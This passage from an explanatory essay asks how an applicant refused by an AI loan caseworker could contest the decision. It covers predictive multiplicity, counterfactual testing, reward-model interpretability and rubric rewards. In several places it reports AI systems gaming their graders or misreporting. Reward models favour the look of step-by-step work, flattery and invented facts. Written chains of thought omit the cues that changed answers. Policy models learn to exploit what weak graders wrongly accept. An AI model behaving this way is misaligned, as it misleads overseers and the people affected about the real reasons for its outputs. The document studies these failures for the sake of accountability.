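Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such clashes are poor grounds for overturning a decision, because most predictive models are wrong somewhere. A clash can still be a reason to investigate. If the applicant's file is accurate, any error in her own case is also an error in her neighbourhood, so finding an error there leaves open the possibility that the model is also wrong about her.

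The argument is even weaker when the model has learned a preference. If the bank wants to decide as its loan officers would, an intuition about repayment may not apply, and the woman would need a sound intuition about the officers themselves. They might even have an abrupt cut-off, accepting gaps of up to six months and disliking anything longer.

### Editing text and watching the reward

To learn why the caseworker's training favoured refusing people like her, someone has to explain the reward model. Its inputs are passages of text rather than rows in a table, and its scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) therefore explains why a reward model prefers one response to another.

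The method uses 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness, harmlessness and length. For each attribute, a language model finds the relevant words in a response. It then rewrites the preferred response to make it worse in that respect, or the rejected one to make it better, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores the new version. If the preference flips, the edit is a counterfactual, and the attribute probably mattered a good deal. If it doesn't flip, the edit shows that the preference would have been the same even with that change.

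In tests on three small open reward models, with 150 comparisons from each of three datasets, the method found edits that flipped the preference from both directions in 69 percent of comparisons about harmlessness, 80 percent of those about helpfulness, and 33 percent of those from a third dataset with much longer responses. Two other ways of generating edits never exceeded 26 percent. So the method often finds an explanation but can't guarantee one, and it can identify only attributes on its list.

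Two reward models preferred an answer that declined to help identify the owner of a phone number. The first reversed its preference when edits made that answer less relevant or less assertive, among other changes. The second reversed only when edits made it less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first model had not detected the privacy problem at all. This matters for appeals because two models can reach the same acceptable result when only one has an acceptable basis for it, and the original scores would not show the difference.

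#### Training a model to explain another

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write short descriptions of what made the reward model prefer one of two responses, instead of using the fixed list. One such description is "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process." To test each description, an editor adds the described feature to the lower-scoring response, whose score should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, whose score should fall. Descriptions that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a further round of training.

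He and colleagues tested the result on 300 new pairs of responses for each of three reward models. Between 38 and 48 percent of the descriptions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and on which language model wrote them. Jiang and colleagues' attributes passed 19 to 23 percent of the time, and descriptions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, passed 35 to 38 percent of the time. Separately, a language model read a description and picked the response that matched it better. It picked the response that the reward model had scored higher 82 to 92 percent of the time.

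These two results differ a lot, and the lower one matters more for an appeal, because a description can fit the winning response without naming anything that raised its score. In the same way, "the applicant with the blue folder" might correctly identify the person a bank refused without explaining why. More than half of the descriptions failed at least one of the editing tests. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, since any change in the score in the right direction is enough, even if the preference does not flip.

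The successful descriptions can be revealing, though. One reward model scored two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The first showed steps leading to v = 24, and the second gave only the number 4. Both are wrong, since v is −1, but the first scored 4.8 and the second 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the second answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation of the scores was faithful, and it showed that the model was rewarding the appearance of careful work. He and colleagues also found a preference for polished, formal wording, which an applicant would want to know about if an employer used such a model to score cover letters.

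The bank would have to adapt these methods, because the responses in its data are just "approve" and "refuse", which leave nothing to edit. It could edit the application instead. If removing the break in employment eliminated the reward gap of 0.7 in favour of refusal, the bank would have good evidence that its reward model had learned to penalise breaks, but not a full explanation of the caseworker's refusal.

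In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) try to summarise whole reward models by using reinforcement learning to distil them into readable rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria. They say this is needed because reward models can learn "behaviors we do not fully understand". The rubric is still a post-hoc approximation, because the original model keeps producing the scores.

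### Looking for reasons inside the model

Another group of methods examines the numbers inside a reward model. As the model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list using a much larger set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Developers train it to reconstruct the original numbers from those few features, then collect the passages that activate each feature and ask a language model what the passages have in common.

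In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied this to reward models trained on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. They extracted 16,384 features and ranked them by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected answers. The top feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. GPT-4o rated how relevant individual features were to safety, and human raters gave exactly the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80 percent of a random sample of 500. This is good evidence that people can agree on what the features are about, but it doesn't establish that any particular feature determined a score.

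Other studies have found a similar mix of promising and puzzling features. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features for judging truthfulness in one of Google's Gemma models. Four relate directly to whether a statement is correct, while others concern, for example, joking or summarising. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) identifies a clear feature for symbolic mathematics but explicitly does not claim that its named features cause the model's reasoning.

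Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, get round the question of cause by building the features into the reward model. Their model, SARM, calculates its reward as

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M,

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is a fixed weight. Strictly speaking this is no longer a post-hoc explanation, because the listed contributions add up to the score exactly. A feature for ethical considerations has a positive weight, for example, and one for harmful advice a negative weight. Zhang and colleagues report little or no cost in accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, ahead of the 72.5 of the next best model in their comparison, which was several times larger.

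The arithmetic is faithful, but the feature names may not be. GPT-4o wrote the names after reading examples, and it labelled one feature "derogatory and offensive" even though the passages that activated it include advice to live frugally, move house often and use aliases. An applicant who learned that this feature had lowered her score might argue that her text wasn't offensive, without knowing what had activated the feature. The sum also starts from features halfway through the model, so it doesn't explain why her text activated this one.

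#### Explaining the choices instead

The bank could also apply a sparse autoencoder to its officers' choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use one to look for readable features that predict which response people chose, without a reward model. A small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

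If lending is similar, a short list might show that officers usually preferred to refuse people with gaps. This would be new information, since no officer had to give a reason. But the list would describe a tendency in the officers' choices, which the reward model may not have learned accurately. Christian and colleagues found that reward models' values also come partly from the language models they start from, and an analysis of the choices alone would miss that influence.

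### When the model writes its own reasons

The bank could ask the AI caseworker to add a paragraph of reasons to each refusal, or to reason in writing before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Such text reads like a human officer's reasons, and unlike a list of weights, it can cite a policy or respond to an objection. However, the caseworker writes it like any other text, one likely word after another, which doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons decided the case.

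A paragraph written after the refusal cannot have influenced it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model uses its earlier words to generate later ones. The chain of thought may still omit something that mattered. To check, the bank could run the woman's file with and without the gap. If removing the gap turned the refusal into an approval, a faithful account of the refusal would have to mention the gap. If the caseworker wrote only about the size of the loan, its account would be unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible.

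Researchers test language models in much the same way. They add a cue to a question, check whether the answer changes, and look for the cue in the model's written reasoning. These experiments have found that models sometimes leave out cues that changed their answers. How often this happens depends on the model and the cue, so the bank could not use a rate measured on exam questions to estimate how often its caseworker leaves out a gap in employment. It would have to measure that on its own files.

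Training could make the problem worse. If the officers had also chosen between written reasons, the caseworker would have learned to write reasons that officers find convincing, whether or not they were the real ones. A language model also writes the descriptions in He and colleagues' work, but those descriptions have an advantage because the editing tests check each one against the reward model's actual scores.

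A misleading explanation can be worse for a loan applicant than none, because she may direct her whole appeal at the wrong issue. Still, if she shows that the loan is well within the bank's own limits, the bank has to grant it or come up with another reason.

### Is the applicant only disputing an approximation?

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge. Someone who disputes a LIME or Shapley explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, "constructed by a different system, using different logic", rather than the model itself. These explanations can also be unstable, differing greatly between two almost identical files that received the same decision. Even a good explanation shows only which features influenced the output, not whether they should have. Leonelli would instead have experts write out the variables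 and their connections in advance, in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. A language model would read the documents, and the network would do the reasoning.

The objection is strongest against LIME, whose weights come from a simple model that played no part in the decision. If the bank tells the woman that each month of her gap lowered her score by four points, and she proves that it should have been two, the caseworker's answer doesn't change. Shapley values have a related weakness. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a version designed around counterfactuals relies heavily on the model's output for files very unlike the applicant's, so it can't reliably reveal even an inaccuracy close to her own file.

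A counterfactual such as "Without the gap, we would have approved your loan" is a claim about the model itself, and anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the file without the gap. The counterfactual may be incomplete, and the bank may have picked it from several, but it isn't an approximation. An anchor is also a claim about the real model's decisions, although it is based on a sample. Leonelli's argument therefore applies to some post-hoc explanations more than others, but his complaint that none of them justifies the decision applies to all.

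Defenders of post-hoc explanations can also reply that an explanation need not be perfect to expose a false fact. Suppose LIME gives a large weight to "months unemployed" and the woman has never been unemployed. She now knows that her file wrongly records her parental leave as unemployment. She can appeal on that ground and prove the error with a letter from her employer, even if LIME's weight was inaccurate. The bank can then correct the entry and run the caseworker again.

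The same reply applies to a claim that the decision used an unlawful factor, which Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems do not cover. If the woman relies on discrimination law, she needs evidence that her parental leave counted against her, and she can use a rough explanation to work out which test to ask for. The strongest evidence would be the caseworker's answer to her file with only the leave removed, which she could get if the bank let her test some changes to the file on the model.

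Research on reward models offers some support for using explanations as leads for further investigation. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine guesses about what a reward model wrongly favours. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often prefers responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, along with a bias towards the styles of particular models. Neither group needed a complete account of how a reward model works to show that it was rewarding the wrong things. But they had unlimited access to the models and thousands of examples, whereas an applicant has one refusal and whatever explanation the bank provides.

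An explanation that doesn't mention parental leave is also poor evidence that the leave didn't affect the score. The method may have missed it, as He and colleagues' descriptions often missed what moved the score. Or the model may have relied on a proxy, a permitted feature that closely tracks a forbidden one. Even if the bank deleted every reference to leave from its files, the caseworker could still respond to eleven months without a payslip. An explanation that listed "irregular income" would then be accurate but omit the reason for it.

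## Evidence that can overturn a decision without explaining the model

The woman in the invented loan case may never learn why the caseworker refused her, but she might still show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could help: disagreement among equally good models, a false entry in her file, and relevant facts the model did not use. She could use any of these without the bank explaining how its model works, but all three assume that there is a correct decision, which is harder to take for granted when a model has learned preferences.

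The easiest case to start with is a lender that uses an ordinary classifier trained on repayment records. As before, x is an applicant's true features, x′ is the features recorded in her file, d is the warranted decision and a is the model's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Equally good classifiers can disagree about an applicant because their developers make choices that the data don't settle, such as the random seed. Researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

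Suppose the lender retrains its classifier, varying these choices at random each time, until it has 100 versions that meet its usual standard of accuracy. It runs one applicant's file through all of them, and 38 approve her while 62 refuse. Whether or not she should get the loan, at least 38 of the models are wrong about her, so a model drawn at random from this process has at least about a 38% chance of deciding her case wrongly.

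Freiesleben and colleagues' fourth theorem puts this generally:

P(a(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(a(x) = 1), P(a(x) = 0)}.

The chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This chance is over all the models that the training process could have produced. The theorem assumes that the applicant's file is accurate and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others. With a small sample of models, the estimate tends to be too low.

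The 0.38 is not the probability that this refusal was wrong. The lender has already chosen its model, and that model refused her, so the refusal is either right or wrong, and the count doesn't show which. The majority of 62 could also be wrong, because all 100 models learned from much the same data and may share a mistake. If all 100 had refused her, the minimum chance of error would be zero, but they could all still be wrong.

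The applicant can show that the refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice. That is a good reason for the lender to reconsider her case, though not by itself a reason to approve her. The spread of the estimates also matters. If they all fall just above or just below the lender's threshold, she is a borderline applicant. If they range from very low to very high, the lender can learn little from its data about people like her.

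#### Choosing the models to compare

The result depends on who picks the comparison models. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who searches for an equally accurate model that reverses one person's decision can nearly always find one. The parties therefore need to draw the models at random or follow a plan registered in advance. Freiesleben and colleagues also want a random sample, built without regard to the applicant's own features.

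Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller share the "conflict ratio" and test how to estimate it. They found that developers need to vary the training data as well as the settings. They made half the cases in an artificial dataset impossible to predict, so good models should have split evenly on them. Ten thousand models trained on the same data agreed far too often, while 200 models, each trained on a random resample, came close to the true split. On criminal justice data, 500 decision trees disagreed on 48 percent of people, compared with 52 percent for a complete set of more than two million trees.

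A lender could therefore keep a few hundred alternative models, or fewer, and run each contested file through them. The lender might still dispute which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues used a generous margin in their experiment on employment data, accepting models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. They warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the sample of models was too uniform. They suggest that reporting the ratio could help companies meet the AI Act's postponed rules on documenting performance for specific people.

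In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied more than 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons and found that similarly accurate models could agree much more than in the theoretical worst case. When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the models' risk scores. A lender with the same policy would approve the applicant above because 38 good models approved her. This would settle her case without establishing who was right, but the lender would have to accept more defaults.

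### A false entry in the file

The fifth theorem covers an applicant who trusts the model but not the data. Suppose the model decides correctly whenever the file is accurate, so that a = d. If she can prove that her true features are x, not the recorded x′, and if a(x) ≠ a(x′), then the original decision was wrong, because d(x) = a(x) ≠ a(x′).

Suppose a lender's records on an applicant include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. The model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.71 with the judgment and 0.86 without it, and the approval threshold is 0.80. Once she proves the mistake, the lender has to approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its own model.

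An applicant can use her existing access rights to find the false entry, but she also needs to know whether it changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let her choose a limited number of alternative files and see the model's estimate for each. She could then find out whether a correction would help before spending weeks collecting proof.

The fourth theorem assumes the file is accurate, while the fifth assumes the model is correct. An applicant who doubts both could ask the lender to run her corrected file through all 100 models. If the number of approvals rose from 38 to 95, the lender could hardly dismiss the change as a quirk of one model.

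### Facts the model never considered

An accurate file may still leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call new information *overruling evidence* if adding it to the known facts changes which decision is warranted. This happens when P(y = 1 | x) and P(y = 1 | x, e) fall on different sides of the threshold, where x is the applicant's recorded features, e is the new information about her, and y = 1 means that she would repay. For example, her recorded features might give her a 0.74 chance of repaying, which rises to 0.88 once the lender also knows that her employer kept her permanent job open during her leave.

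The argument for considering such evidence is that people should base their beliefs on everything relevant they know. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out this principle of total evidence in 1947. Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that a lender with exact probabilities will, on average, make no more wrong decisions after considering extra evidence. The proof works for an approval threshold of 0.50, but at other thresholds the number of wrong decisions can rise. Suppose every applicant has a 0.81 chance of repaying and the threshold is 0.80. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 19 percent of them. New evidence divides the applicants into two equal groups, with chances of 0.79 and 0.83. The lender now refuses everyone in the lower group, most of whom would have repaid, and its error rate rises to 48 percent.

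A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a bad loan costs the lender four times as much as a missed good one. At that ratio, considering new evidence still lowers the lender's average cost slightly, so it has a reason to do so, but the evidence won't always favour applicants.

In practice, a lender rarely has a model that can calculate the effect of a letter from an employer, so the applicant has to argue that the letter makes her likely enough to repay, and the two sides may negotiate. She will send only what helps her, so a careful reviewer would also ask what is missing. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to accept new evidence when the model is weak or very uncertain about the person, and a high conflict ratio would be one sign of that. They suggest that the GDPR's right to put one's side of the case may already entitle people to submit such evidence.

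### A right to test the system

*Beyond Explanation* proposes a broader form of testing called counterfactual interrogation. Anyone who received an adverse decision could submit altered versions of their own file and watch whether the result changed, without first filing a lawsuit or hiring a lawyer. The proposal starts from five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- **Opacity:** the person receives no reason.
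- **Explanation without evidence:** she receives a reason but cannot check it.
- **Evidence without a forum:** she has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- **A forum without standards:** someone hears her appeal, but nothing defines when it should succeed.
- **Standards without remedies:** she wins, and nobody corrects the decision.

Most research and regulation concerns opacity, whereas counterfactual interrogation is meant to help people who have an explanation but can't check it. A person who is told her risk score was 0.73 knows what the system calculated, but not whether it used the right data or would have treated a similar person differently.

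The paper supports this with a survey of 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had some access to evidence about the system, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. That one success was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. Among challengers with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference.

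These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Lawyers tend to decline cases they can't prove, and a strong case may be what persuades a judge to order disclosure. *Beyond Explanation* acknowledges these selection effects and does not claim that access causes success. The coding makes the problem worse, because it counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and such plaintiffs probably had better cases anyway. One researcher coded everything, and the totals differ slightly between the paper's tables. The survey also includes enforcement actions that have little to do with appealing a decision, such as one over hidden fees at the delivery company Grubhub.

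#### How a test would work

Under the proposal, a person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered files. For each one, the system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but no details of the model's workings. The organisation would have to run the tests on the model version that made the decision. If it hadn't kept that version, the person would get the benefit of the doubt.

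The paper's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. A change that reverses the decision would always be grounds for appeal, and a change that moves the person by more than 15 percentile points usually would be too. The 15-point threshold is meant to exclude ordinary noise, but it is based on informal tests.

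This right would let the woman in the loan case choose which change to test, whereas the bank chooses the change in a counterfactual explanation. She could replace her eleven months of parental leave with the same period of full-time study. If the caseworker then approved her, she would have evidence for a discrimination claim, because the caseworker had penalised parental leave specifically rather than any gap.

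#### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

Companies could object that this would be expensive. *Beyond Explanation* estimates that about 4 percent of Americans with active credit dispute their credit reports each year, at $5 to $10 per dispute, and expects similar demand for testing. Each case could cost more, though, because someone has to judge whether each suspicious difference is justified. Many people would also need help designing good tests, so the paper recommends standard sets of changes and publicly funded testing services.

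Applicants might use the tests to learn how to beat the system. The paper points out that 50 queries cover less than one percent of the possible files, too few to reconstruct the model, but an applicant could find a useful trick with far fewer. It estimates that two to five can show whether a factor matters, which might be enough to discover that a system scores longer cover letters higher. The risk seems acceptable for facts that applicants have to prove, such as income, but greater for style. For fraud detection, where gaming would defeat the purpose, licensed representatives would run the tests. Organisations could also cheat by making a system behave better under test than in use, so regulators would need records and unannounced checks.

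Testing would protect trade secrets better than disclosing the code, because people would see only outputs. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that even testing might expose proprietary information, but argue that a right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence. They add that an organisation that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Using the same evidence against a reward model

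A bank could retrain its reward model on resamples of the loan officers' choices, keep the versions that predict other choices about equally well, and count how many score refusing the woman higher than approving her. These versions could disagree substantially, as the ten scoring heads did. But the caseworker makes the decision, so the bank would also have to train a new caseworker from each reward model, which would cost much more.

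If 38 of 100 such caseworkers approved her, the fourth theorem would still hold regardless of what the models learned to predict, because its proof requires only that one of the two decisions is right. At least 38 percent of the caseworkers would be wrong, whether the right decision depends on her being likely enough to repay or on what most of the officers would decide. Agreement among the caseworkers would prove little about repayment, since all 100 might have learned from the officers to count gaps against applicants.

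For some decisions, neither answer is right in this sense. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied a selective American university that scored applicants with models trained on its past admissions decisions. Two similarly accurate models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. This disagreement shows that an applicant's rank was partly arbitrary, but not that one model was mistaken, because no later event reveals who should have been admitted. The practical harm was small in this case. When the study randomly varied which model's score admissions officers saw for 19,545 applications, a more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. The officers read the whole application and treated the score as one consideration among many, whereas the bank's caseworker decides alone.

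Correcting a false entry works better against a learned preference. If the bank believes its caseworker is right to decide as the officers would, it should accept the caseworker's answer on an accurate file. The woman can make this argument without settling whether the bank's real aim is repayment. The bank should test the correction in several wordings, because a language model may respond to the phrasing as well as the fact. If the caseworker picks its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the bank also has to compare those probabilities before and after the correction, because a caseworker with an 80 percent chance of refusing would approve about one in five reruns of an unchanged file.

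A language model can read new evidence that a classifier with fixed inputs couldn't accept, such as an employer's letter, so the bank could add the letter and run the case again. But if the officers never saw such letters when they made their choices, nobody knows whether the model has learned to weigh them sensibly.

### Which decisions have a fact behind them

Whether this evidence can show that a decision was wrong depends less on the software than on what the decision is about.

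| Decision | Fact that could show it was wrong | What a written policy has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing a student of cheating | Who wrote the work | What help the student may use |
| Refusing a loan | Whether the applicant would repay | How likely repayment must be |
| Cutting a benefit | The claimant's work and income | The conditions for receiving it |
| Rating a prisoner's risk | Whether the prisoner reoffends | What counts as reoffending |
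| Choosing whom to admit or interview | None that settles the choice | The qualities sought and their priority |

Even a fact that seems plain may depend on written rules. The Catalan prison system counts someone as a recidivist only if they receive a new prison sentence and enter prison to serve it. Because courts are slow, a released person may return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence, which does not count as recidivism. To label past releases, Singh and Castillo had to turn the legal rules into an algorithm and revise it until its labels matched those of specialists. A prisoner wrongly labelled a recidivist could use those rules to show the mistake.

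In admissions and hiring, a policy also has to define what a good decision is. Suppose an employer states that relevant experience matters most and that career breaks do not count. A rejected candidate can then offer proof of her experience, or test whether removing a break from her application raises her score. If the employer has only a model trained on managers' preferences, she may be able to prove that her score was arbitrary, but she has no standard for showing that she should have been interviewed.

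## Rewards built from written rules and rubrics

An employer or lender that writes down its standard can also build the reward from it. Software computes a structured reward from named parts, such as written rules, rated attributes or the items of a rubric. If the bank had used one, the woman could have seen which part of her score counted against her. Designs differ in how much they still leave to a learned model, and she may again get no reason for the parts that model scores.

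### Rules that a program can check

The simplest structured reward is a program that tests facts from the file against a written condition and returns 1 or 0, with no learning involved. The lender in Tajouri and colleagues' example could check its 45 percent debt limit this way. Developers use such rewards to train models in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with the known one or run tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat such a reward as a rubric with a single item and a weight of 1.

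An applicant can dispute the figures in her file or the limit, and nobody has to interpret the reward. But a program can check only what someone has defined exactly. Dividing debts by income is easy, but deciding whether someone who has been on parental leave has stable employment takes judgement. The bank could define stability as no gap longer than six months. A program would then refuse every applicant whose leave lasted longer than that, though she would know which rule to contest.

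### Attributes with weights

Another design rates each application on several named attributes and adds up the weighted ratings. Suppose the bank's model gives the woman 0.9 for affordability, 1.0 for her payment record and 0.2 for stability. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, her score is 0.36 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.72. She can see that stability lowered her score and argue for a better rating or a smaller weight.

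If the model learned to rate stability from officers' ratings, though, the 0.2 is itself a small learned score, and the bank may have no reason to give for it. Developers may also fit the weights to people's choices, as the researchers working on heart transplants did. That is sensible for finding out what people value, but a bank that got its weights this way could defend them only by citing its officers' preferences.

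### Rules and rubrics that a model grades

A language model can apply criteria that are too imprecise for a program to check. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this to control how a chatbot refuses unsafe requests. Human preferences alone had caused odd results. For example, some annotators ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

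Mu and colleagues split a written policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. The weights are learned from example answers ranked according to the written policy, so a critic could check them against the policy. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

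OpenAI added this sum to the score of an ordinary reward model. Adding the two limits what a challenge can achieve. Suppose the bank did the same. If its written rules favoured approving the woman by 0.5 but the learned score still favoured refusing her by 0.7, the total would favour refusal by 0.2.

Rubric rewards can do without the learned score. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, a grader marks each item as satisfied (c = 1) or not (c = 0), each item has a weight w, and the reward is

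r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives much the same weighted sum as the general form, but allows marks other than 0 and 1.

#### Three items and one refusal

Suppose the bank drops its reward model and scores applications directly with a three-item rubric. It approves anyone who scores at least 0.75.

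| Item | Weight | Grader's verdict on the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments take no more than 35 percent of income | 4 | Yes |
| No missed loan payment in three years | 3 | Yes |
| Continuous employment for two years | 3 | No |

She scores 7/10, or 0.70, so the bank refuses her. She can now challenge three different things.

The applicant can dispute how the grader applied the third item. She can argue that she was employed throughout her leave because her employer kept her job open, so the grader was wrong to treat eleven months without a payslip as a break. She can dispute the rule, arguing that the bank should not ask about continuous employment because the question disadvantages parents. Or she can accept the rule and the verdict but dispute the item's weight, perhaps because the bank's lending guide calls employment history a secondary consideration.

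| Successful challenge | Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the application | Third verdict becomes yes | 10/10 = 1.00 | Approve |
| To the rule | Bank deletes the third item | 7/7 = 1.00 | Approve |
| To the weight | Third weight falls from 3 to 2 | 7/9 = 0.78 | Approve |

Even if the bank lowers the weight, its decision might not change. At a weight of 2.5, she would score 7/9.5, or 0.74, and the bank would still refuse her. The weight has to fall to about 2.33 before the decision changes.

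With the original weights, an applicant who fails any one item scores at most 0.70, which is too low for approval, so the bank in effect requires all three. Continuous employment has a weight of only 3 out of 10, yet nobody can get a loan without it. An applicant who knew the threshold as well as the weights could object to this requirement, which the bank might not have noticed.

She also needs to see the separate verdicts. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that a sum can give the same reward to different patterns of verdicts. Here, someone who had missed a payment but never stopped working would also score 0.70. They propose replacing the sum with a statistical model that treats the whole pattern as evidence of quality. The model performed slightly better in training, by 1.7 points on their main measure, but a refused applicant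 would find her score harder to recalculate.

It is less obvious what would make a weight of 3 wrong. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argues that some values have no common measure, so there are no correct weights. The argument is persuasive for a platform balancing free expression against users' safety. It is weaker for a lender that wants only to be repaid, because the lender can check in its records how well employment gaps predict default. If the records show little connection, the woman has a good case against the weight. If the lender also wants to be fair to parents, repayment records can't determine how much that fairness should count, and she would have to rely on the lender's stated priorities or on the law.

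#### What rubrics gain and lose

Training with rubrics can produce better models than training with overall ratings. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model to answer medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9 percent after training on a grader's overall ratings. It scored 34.8 percent when the grader had rubrics written by humans, and 35.9 percent when another language model had drafted the rubrics from reference answers. When the rubrics were drafted without reference answers, the score was 32.0 percent.

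Other gains have been smaller. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on rubric scores raised the average score on 81 test prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30. The researchers also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which probably inflated the gains.

Two of Gunjal and colleagues' findings are a problem for appeals. They got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights. They found fixed weights more interpretable but brittle and hard to tune. With a single rating, the woman would know the criteria but not which one she failed, which would leave her almost where she started. They also got better results from a new rubric for each question than from a fixed list of general criteria. Writing new rubrics is harmless in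 a medical quiz, but a bank that wrote one for each applicant would be judging people by different rules.

### How often graders agree

Graders do make mistakes, as the woman's challenge to the third verdict assumes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared five graders with a panel of three stronger language models on rubrics for medical and scientific answers. The best grader agreed with the panel's majority on about 93 percent of items, and the worst agreed on 62 percent of the medical ones. A grader's size and cost greatly affect its accuracy. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the smallest grader judged 44 percent of statements correctly and the largest judged 94 percent correctly.

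In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, most disagreements were over items that the grader accepted and the panel rejected. The opposite error, rejecting an item the panel accepted, would hurt a loan applicant, and the best grader made it on about 3 percent of items. If this error were as common with loan files and each error were independent, about 9 percent of files with three items would contain at least one wrongly rejected item. The bank would need to measure its own rate, because the comparison used medical answers and the panel's verdicts are only a good approximation of human experts' verdicts.

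The wrong acceptances fell into a few recurring types. Some graders marked an item with two requirements as satisfied when the answer met only one. Others credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that addressed the general topic but missed the specific point. A bank could prevent some of these errors by giving each item a single requirement. It could also keep the grader's written explanation of each verdict, which an applicant could compare with her file.

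These weaknesses matter more in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever its grader wrongly accepts. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked which rubric items the grader newly marked as satisfied. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of these items that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Developers still use weak graders partly because strong ones cost more to run.

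Accurate grading does not make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with the strong grader, panel members using the medical rubrics preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers covered more but were much less concise and somewhat less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on items that rewarded answers for containing something, and few items penalised errors or padding.

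An omission can also harm an applicant. The bank's rubric has no item for a permanent contract. If the bank added one with a weight of 2, the woman would score 9/12 and reach the 0.75 she needs without disputing any existing item.

### Training against a written constitution

A developer can also start with a general document and have a model interpret it. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Mu and colleagues describe it, a language model compares answers under principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons. They object that this gives the language model a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful, and that a reward model may lose some of the intended behaviour when it has to learn rules from examples.

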